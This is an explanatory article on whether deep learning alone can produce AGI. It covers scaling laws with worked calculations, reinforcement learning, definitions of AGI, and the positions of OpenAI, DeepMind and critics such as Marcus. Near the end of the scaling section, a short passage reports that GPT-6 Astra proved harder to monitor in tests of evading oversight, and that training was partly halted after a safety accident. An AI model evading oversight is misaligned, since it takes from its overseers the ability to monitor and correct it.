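# Whether deep learning alone will lead to artificial general intelligence

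## What deep learning, symbolic AI and "alone" mean in this dispute

In deep learning, engineers train a many-layered artificial neural network on data, adjusting its numerical weights to reduce its error, instead of writing out the steps a program should follow. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers use it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning will lead to AGI alone, without other methods. Some expect larger versions of present systems to be enough. Others think neural networks can get there, but only with a few more ideas. A third group thinks engineers will have to build in symbolic machinery, meaning explicit rules of the kind that dominated AI research for decades. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) dates the dispute to 1988, when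 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn questioned whether neural networks could explain systematicity, the way a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

### How a neural network learns

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations on numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer's output is the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, usually by gradient descent. This procedure calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error.

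A network with a single weight *w* can show how training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. With *w* = 1 the network answers 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. One more step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* close to 3. The network learns to multiply by three without a programmer writing that rule. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in the same way, using a method called backpropagation to compute the slopes efficiently.

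A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the start of a sentence, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. Attention lets the calculation at each position draw on the earlier tokens in proportions that depend on the learned weights. To write text, the system picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. This training does not target grammar, facts or logic directly, so a model learns them at this stage only because they help it predict the next token.

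A model trained by prediction learns from text that people have already written. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error from a reward signal, makes the model less dependent on that text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) describes it as learning from the consequences of particular actions. In a typical use, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more probable. This doesn't require a person to supply a worked solution, but someone must supply a reward that a computer can calculate, which is easy for a sum and hard for an essay.

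### The grandparent rule, written and learned

Symbolic AI consists of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, set out the standard form of such a rule, an if-then statement that one reads from right to left. For "grandparent" it is:

grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)

Suppose a symbolic AI program holds the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that same Y is a parent of Z. It also holds two facts, parent(ada, ben) and parent(ben, cleo). The program substitutes names for the letters until both conditions match facts it holds, then adds grandparent(ada, cleo). The rule works for a family of any size, and for people born after the programmer wrote it. The program can also print the two facts behind each conclusion. But it can't use a photograph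 of a family, or a letter that mentions "Nan", until somebody converts them into facts of this form. If a clerk has entered one parent wrongly, the program will consistently draw wrong conclusions from that entry.

A neural network has to learn the relation from examples. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes an early network built by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Its data were two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts about who was related to whom. Hinton trained the network on 100 of those facts. When the weights were inspected afterwards, they showed that the network had learned features nobody had put into its input, such as the division between the English and Italian families. Admirers of neural networks value this ability. But the design was limited because each person had a separate input code, so the network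 would have had no trained weights for a twenty-fifth person, whereas the letters X, Y and Z in the written rule stand for anyone.

Later researchers built neurosymbolic systems, which join neural learning to an explicit symbolic component or to a logical structure that people designed. Dong and colleagues did the latter, with a network whose wiring copies the form of a logical rule. It applies the same small network to every pair or triple of people, and handles the step "there is some Y such that" by taking the largest value over all candidates for Y. Because the number of weights does not depend on the number of people, they could train it on families of 20 and test it on families of 100, where it made no mistakes. In *ANDRE* (2026), a learner receives facts about mothers and fathers together with examples of grandparents, and recovers four readable rules: mother of a mother, father of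 a father, mother of a father, father of a mother. Together these amount to the written rule, but the designers had already limited the choice to three variables and six possible conditions.

Evans and Grefenstette, who worked at DeepMind, compared neural networks with symbolic programs that search for rules fitting a set of examples. (People usually write symbolic rules by hand, but programs can learn them too.) The symbolic programs produce rules that a person can read and verify, and they generalise from a handful of examples, but a few wrong labels can stop them from finding the intended rule, and they cannot work from raw pixels. Dong and colleagues add that the search grows exponentially with the complexity of the rules. Neural networks tolerate wrong labels and can work from pixels, but what they learn is hard to read, and they did badly on cases much larger than those in training.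 A network that had learned to add 10-digit numbers might manage 20 digits but deteriorate at 100. Evans and Grefenstette's own hybrid still performed reasonably with up to a fifth of its training labels wrong, but it needed so much memory that they could test it only on small problems.

Those comparisons date from 2017 and concern small networks, each trained on one task. A current language model is trained on text about a vast number of families and can usually identify Cleo's grandmother without being given the rule. The two sides dispute how it does this. It may have learned something that works like the written rule and applies to any family, or a large stock of regularities that hold for families resembling those in the training text.

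### Which AGI?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where many researchers expect deep learning or its direct successors to reach AGI, define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on AGI than the charter did.

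*Position* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposes a scale, called Levels of AGI, instead of a single threshold. A system's level depends on how well it performs most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
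| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

"Skilled" here describes people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scale is less exact than it looks, because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, how human percentiles translate into levels still needs to be specified further.

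Morris and colleagues then placed other people's definitions on the scale, at widely separated levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle almost any subject, which corresponds to level 1. Several well-known definitions, including the one by Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, fit level 2, which no public system had reached when Morris and colleagues wrote in September 2023. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. So for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, deep learning had produced AGI by 2023, while under the charter's definition the question is whether it can match the top 1% of skilled adults.

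Whether a definition of AGI requires "most" abilities or all of them matters as much as the percentile it sets. Burnell and colleagues, a later DeepMind group, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. A system that does excellent work but cannot retain what it learned the day before would fail this standard, though it could still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if most paid work doesn't require that ability. Burnell and colleagues also observe that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context, so the choice between "most" and "all" nearly settles whether such systems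 qualify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on deep learning alone, also requires reliability comparable to a person's. A system that performs very well on average but occasionally fails in absurd ways might pass a percentile test without meeting his requirement.

Forecasts can shift by decades depending on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a literature synthesis from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people in the same organisation with the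 same data still reach very different conclusions. They base this judgement on their reading of the field, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers checked, but it seems right for the dispute over deep learning too.

### Three readings of "alone"

The definitions of AGI from OpenAI and DeepMind don't specify how the system must work. Morris and colleagues state this as a principle, "capabilities, not processes", under which a machine made entirely of hand-written rules would be an AGI if it performed well enough. The question of method therefore depends entirely on what "alone" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

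On a scale-only reading, transformers, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning will lead to AGI if engineers scale them up with more data and computation. An all-neural reading also allows new ideas, such as a different network design or a way of learning continually after training, as long as trained weights still do the computation. A neural-core reading allows the network to call outside software, such as a calculator, a program interpreter or a proof assistant, which checks every step of a formally written proof. Four imaginary systems, each good enough to count as AGI, show where these readings differ.

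| How the system works | Scale-only | All-neural | Neural-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger transformer with no outside software | yes | yes | yes |
| A network with a newly invented learned memory and no outside software | no | yes | yes |
| A much larger transformer that writes programs and runs them in an interpreter | no | no | yes |
| A rule engine that reasons, with networks only to read images and speech | no | no | no |

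Suppose that two engineers have built a level 2 system together, a large transformer with a new kind of learned memory. For exact work, it writes short programs and runs them in an interpreter. One engineer tells reporters that deep learning alone has produced AGI, because every ability came from training and the interpreter is only a tool, like pencil and paper. Her colleague disagrees, because the system stalled until they added the memory and it gets long sums wrong without the interpreter. Switching off the interpreter would not settle the matter, even if scores fell by exactly the amount both had predicted, because the engineers disagree about what "alone" allows.

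The grandparent example raises the same difficulty on a small scale. A model might answer the question about Cleo directly from its weights, or it might write out the rule and pass it to a logic program. In the second case, the network finds the rule and the symbolic program does the deduction. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its tools, but they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent once she has a calculator. The dispute over tools is largely about whether that concession defeats their approach.

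### What DeepMind counts as the current paradigm

Statements from the companies usually concern something broader than the scale-only reading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for avoiding severe harm from level 4 AGI, gives the clearest definition. The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep developing within the "current paradigm", which it defines by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, the central role of learning and search in turning those resources into capabilities, and algorithmic innovation that makes learning and search more efficient. Its examples are large language models and DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which combined trained networks with a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves.

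They also count the software built around the models as part of the paradigm, including tool use and the agents that developers make by adding code around a model. Their only examples of what would fall outside it are uploading human minds into computers and systems that make minimal use of learning, which would include the old programs of hand-written rules.

This definition is broad enough to include new network designs, which count as algorithmic innovation, and transformers that run programs in an interpreter. Even the rule learner in *ANDRE* would be hard to exclude under its literal wording, since it learns. Shah and colleagues doubt that present architectures allow enough step-by-step reasoning for a model to rebuild its own concepts while it works, and they suggest that this may need significant architectural innovation. If "deep learning alone" meant only scaling up current models,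 that would be a reason to answer no, at least for anyone whose idea of AGI includes this ability. Under their definition, such innovation counts as progress within the paradigm. They also argue that the paradigm will keep its lead over any rival, but someone could accept that argument and still believe that making today's models larger will never be enough.

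## The case that scaling present methods is enough

OpenAI's executives have publicly defended scaling for years, and in stronger terms as their models improved. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that deep learning "worked" and "got predictably better with scale", and that OpenAI had devoted increasing resources to it (quoted in The Decoder). He described deep learning as an algorithm that can learn any distribution of data, or even the underlying rules that produce the data (VentureBeat). He concluded, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024).

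By January 2025 Altman was more confident, writing in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He didn't name scaling as the method, and he opened the essay by announcing that OpenAI had moved into "the next paradigm", models capable of complex reasoning. These are language models that OpenAI trained further with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text that serves as working memory) before they answer. Someone who defended scaling in early 2024 would mostly have meant bigger networks and more text. OpenAI has since added to the methods it proposes to scale, which makes the position harder to refute.

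Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI". By text models he meant the GPT series, which also handles speech and images with the same architecture. OpenAI had just closed its video generator, Sora, which Brockman described as part of a different branch of the technology. He attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power. He said that world models (learned models that predict how a situation will change) also produce good results, and when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one branch, he answered "absolutely, yes". The decision is therefore evidence of where OpenAI expects the best return on scarce chips, but only weak evidence about whether the other branch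 would have worked.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines AGI loosely, as systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a reporter asked whether his statement was an official declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the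 word had become a marketing term.

Brockman's colleagues were more cautious, or at least vaguer. A few days before the launch, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), published a week before the launch, reports that Altman told *TIME* he expected to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026, and that Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, told the magazine the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae notes that no scale exists for measuring that percentage. Brockman had said "70 to 80%" in the spring, according to R&D World. The three men disagree about dates and about what AGI means, but none of them publicly doubts the method. They also run a company that raised $122 billion in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan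 To Win*, so their statements are poor evidence that the method will succeed, though they are good evidence of OpenAI's strategy.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told *TIME* that one aim of the company's research is to automate the work of an AI researcher. If that succeeded, scaling would only have to produce a system good enough to find whatever ideas are still missing, rather than reach AGI directly. A critic could reply that AGI would then depend on those ideas, even if an AI system found them. The critic would be right if the claim is that scaling alone is enough.

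### From more computation to lower error

Altman explains the reasoning most fully in *Three Observations*, from February 2025. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He cites scaling laws as support, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used.

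The best-known one comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the average error per token, the negative logarithm described in the previous section. N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because a writer may choose any of several reasonable next words. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, with A = 406.4, and the third is the extra error from limited data, with B = 410.7.

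"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the size term in the paper's formula for predicted error is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted error of 1.94. Making both the network and the data ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.34, about 2.19, and the data term by 10^0.28, about 1.91, which lowers the predicted error to 1.81. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

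The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and repeated the fit. The original constants did not match the data well, and the stated uncertainty was far too small for the number of models trained. Their corrected formula has E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2085, with exponents of 0.348 and 0.366.

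| Part of the error | Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times both | Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The correction doesn't change the practical advice. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio under the corrected fit, whereas the published constants would have implied several times as much data. But the corrected floor is higher, which leaves less to gain, and the same hundredfold increase in computation lowers the error by 0.09 instead of 0.12. Nobody has observed the floor, which both teams inferred from the way the curve bends.

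Neither fit quite matches the logarithm Altman describes. On the published constants, the first hundredfold increase reduces the gap between the error and the floor from 0.25 to 0.12, and a second reduces it to 0.06. The second increase is a hundred times larger than the first but removes about half as much error, whereas a logarithm would give equal gains. The two descriptions agree only if each halving of the remaining error counts as the same gain in intelligence, and the formula doesn't justify that choice of unit.

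### From lower error to general ability

The formula concerns predicting the next token, which no definition of AGI mentions. Altman and Brockman both connect the two by arguing that to predict text very well, a network must eventually learn whatever produced it. Brockman told Kantrowitz that deep learning can learn the rules that generated the data and then apply them in new contexts. The grandparent rule shows why this is plausible. A network that had learned an equivalent of the rule would predict well even in stories about unfamiliar families, so training, which reduces prediction error, would favor learning it.

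Chinchilla gave this argument some early support. DeepMind had already trained another model, Gopher, with about the same computation but four times as many parameters and much less text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher. Although DeepMind had not trained it for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it also scored 67.5% on the exam, against Gopher's 60%.

A fall of 0.12 in the error also means more than it seems to. The error is a logarithm for a single token, so differences add up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the larger model in the worked example would give the text that actually follows a probability about 200,000 times higher. Long tasks magnify small gains in a similar way. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one task in 200. At 99% per step it finishes 60% of them. (This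 assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't go back and repair them.)

However, L is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy words in ordinary sentences. A skill might matter for only one token in 10,000, such as a token that gives the result of a difficult deduction. If a model went from giving the correct token a probability of 1% to giving it 99%, L would fall by less than 0.0005. Whether or not a model acquired the skill would therefore have hardly any visible effect on the curve. So even if the formula holds perfectly, we can't use it to predict whether the abilities that matter for AGI will arrive.

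Researchers have checked how well error predicts performance on particular tasks, with mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its score on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed a wider range of published results and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest it jumped, fluctuated or got worse. This weakens the claim that anyone can use the scaling law to forecast when a given ability will appear, but it does less to weaken the broader claim that larger models are generally more capable.

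Another problem with training models to predict text is that people write false things, and a good predictor will write them too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on questions that many people answer wrongly, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Later training has changed how chatbots respond to such questions, but it rewards something other than the most likely next word. Anyone who thinks scaling is enough now has to defend scaling this additional training as well.

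### Scaling practice and thinking time

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports one of the clearest measurements of what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct final answers and a required format. During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length.

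Longer chains help because they give the network more computation for each answer. The network produces each token in one pass through its layers, and later passes can use the tokens from earlier ones. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering therefore does about a thousand times as much computation as one that writes ten. Researchers call the computation used to produce an answer inference-time compute, and Altman includes it in his first observation among the resources that determine intelligence.

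A model can also use more computation by attempting a problem many times. If it solves a problem once in five tries, ten independent tries will include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The system must then pick out the right attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74% of AIME problems with a single attempt, 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. Raising the score from 74% to 93% took a thousand times as much computation, as expected if accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation.

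In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study whether reinforcement learning follows a scaling law of its own. As computation increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. From the early part of a run they could predict the result of continuing to 100,000 processor hours, which supports Altman's claim that gains are predictable. But the level at which performance flattened varied between training recipes. Past a certain point, more computation with the same recipe adds very little, and researchers have to improve the recipe.

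It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that training made the models quicker to find solutions they could already reach, and narrowed the range of approaches they tried. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported in *ProRL* that it solved some problems the original model failed however many attempts it made. Both results could be right, since Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training runs. The case for scaling depends on the Nvidia result holding in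 general.

By 2026 OpenAI was applying both kinds of computation to much longer work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes, according to Business Standard. The better-trained model achieved more in about half the time, so thinking time is partly a substitute for training. Minutes are only a rough measure of computation, though, because faster hardware also shortens them. In a demonstration that *TIME* watched, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts and assembled a possible proof, according to Infobae. Brockman also described a physicist who received a solution after 12 hours to a problem he had worked on for some time, but named neither the physicist nor the problem.

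Most of these measurements come from mathematics, programming and computer use, where a program can check the result. Supporters of scaling expect the skills to carry over to work that is harder to check, such as judging a legal strategy or raising a child. If the skills don't carry over, reinforcement learning could produce a system that excels at mathematics and programming but doesn't meet any definition of AGI that requires every mental faculty.

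### Marcus's objection and the capability trend

In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus criticized Altman for treating scaling laws as "a property of the universe". Marcus said they are empirical observations like Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, and that Moore's Law ran out. He argued that scaling had already begun to fade. Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve", he said, and GPT-5, for which Altman had raised expectations for three years, was "just okay". Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" supporters of scaling often cite, has praised Marcus for insisting on the limits of language models.

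Marcus is right that the formulas are empirical. Hoffmann and colleagues derived theirs by fitting a curve, and no theory guarantees that it continues beyond the models they measured. But the comparison with Moore's Law helps him less than he suggests, because Moore's Law held for about half a century and transformed the world before it faded. Altman makes the same comparison in *Three Observations*, claiming that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, much faster than Moore's Law. Advocates of scaling might need such a regularity to last only another ten years.

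The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale to measure whether progress is fading. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Epoch's statistical model estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. In an analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. That period included the disappointing launches of Llama 4 and GPT-5, which evidently did not mean that progress at the frontier had slowed.

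This answers Marcus's claim that progress had faded, but it doesn't establish that scaling caused the progress. The faster growth began in the year when companies introduced reasoning models, so a new method may explain much of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months since 2012, though larger training runs still accounted for most of the improvement in its data. The index also measures only the abilities that its benchmarks test, and a model that improves on every benchmark may still make the absurd errors that Marcus collects, such as drawing five hands when the user asked for three. Brockman accepts that the technology is "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some very basic ones. He expects the weakest abilities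 to improve with the rest, but the index can't confirm this because it is an average.

### Power, chips, data and money

If each step requires a hundred times more computation, the case for scaling also depends on whether anyone can supply it. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch, 2024) examines the limits set by electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large networks of chips. It concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 340,000 times the computation used to train Chinchilla, or between two and three more of the hundredfold steps in the worked example.

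Power was the tightest of the four constraints. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI processors (GPUs) at its Stargate site in Texas. If each GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the total is about 200 megawatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, 2025) projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, at least 20 times as much. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but they still have to find the generating capacity and connect it in time.

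Epoch estimated in 2024 that chip factories could support a somewhat larger training run than the power supply could. But training has to compete with customers for the chips. In April 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems. In June he predicted, according to Big Technology, that the world would never have enough to meet demand. Inference-time scaling makes this competition worse, because a model that runs for hours to answer a question takes up chips that could be training its successor.

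The scaling formula itself implies that training data may run short. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 41 trillion parameters and some 800 trillion tokens of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Images, video and text written by models could fill the gap, and reinforcement learning needs checkable problems more than it needs prose. But the Chinchilla constants describe training on human text and may not apply unchanged to other data.

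Even if the data can be found, the original formula predicts that such a run would bring the error to within about 0.04 of the floor, and the corrected one to within 0.02. Almost all the improvement in prediction that these formulas allow would then have been made. Models could still become more capable, because the remaining error might well include the rare, difficult tokens that matter most. But if AGI has not arrived by that point, larger training runs on human text are unlikely to produce it, and reaching it will depend on reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

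Sevilla and colleagues expected this growth to require hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman argues in his third observation that the economic value of intelligence grows so steeply that he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop. He offers no measurement to support this, and it is the only one of his three observations that investors have to take almost entirely on trust.

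OpenAI's Pachocki also said developers must be prepared to "withhold further scaling" when their confidence in safety is too low, as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports. According to Fried, the company told reporters that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI had already shut down parts of Astra's training in August 2026, after what Altman called a "legitimate AI safety accident".

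## The case for neural networks plus a few new ideas

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, agrees with OpenAI's leaders that present techniques have plenty of room to improve, but he is less sure that improving them will be enough. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and that if pushed he would bet on needing them. His candidates were continual learning (learning after training without losing earlier skills), better memory, better long-term planning, and more selective use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. He had no doubt that large foundation models, networks such as Google's Gemini trained on very broad data and then adapted to many uses, would be a key component of AGI. He was unsure only whether AGI would need other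 components too.

Hassabis doesn't insist that the other components be neural. When Kantrowitz asked whether a system with a lot of hard-coded machinery could count as AGI, he first said no, then said it depended on how much. He spoke well of hybrids such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which uses a hand-written search through possible moves. He did insist on learning, which he called synonymous with intelligence. He doubts that scale alone will lead to AGI and leaves open whether an all-neural system will.

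Hassabis's forecasts have shortened quickly. He defines AGI as having every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a theory as original as general relativity. In January he placed it five to ten years away, and in the spring he told a Stanford audience to expect it in about 2030. Marcus (2026) objected at the time in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, siding with the January forecast. By October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which carries his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*.

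The contrast was a little unfair, because Hassabis had also stood by an estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, in a conversation with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the newsletter A Letter a Day transcribed. His October forecast is harder to explain. In April he had named continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his new confidence to progress with autonomous agents, which does not solve any of those problems. It adds that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention. His list of missing abilities is therefore better evidence than his dates. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 he has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent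 company, Alphabet, while someone else runs the laboratory day to day.

Other researchers at DeepMind have named similar gaps. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini until he left Google that same August, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Shane Legg, another co-founder, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that a model's context window was like working memory and its weights were like the slow learning of the cortex. He said models had nothing in between, like the episodic memory that lets a person retain a single event. Legg thought researchers knew how to approach this gap, and gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

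Two prominent researchers who have left OpenAI hold related views. One is Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, who calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). Hassabis answered that "we never left the age of research", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Sutskever made his remark in a November 2025 interview with Patel, where his main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, and said he would expect a classmate who did well after 100 hours to have a better career.

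Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He said that models could not remember what a user had told them, did not handle images and sound well enough, and could not operate a computer reliably. The last criticism is now dated, given GPT-6 Astra's results on computer tasks, but the one about memory still holds, and Hassabis, Vinyals and Legg all make some version of it.

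### Extending the paradigm or replacing it

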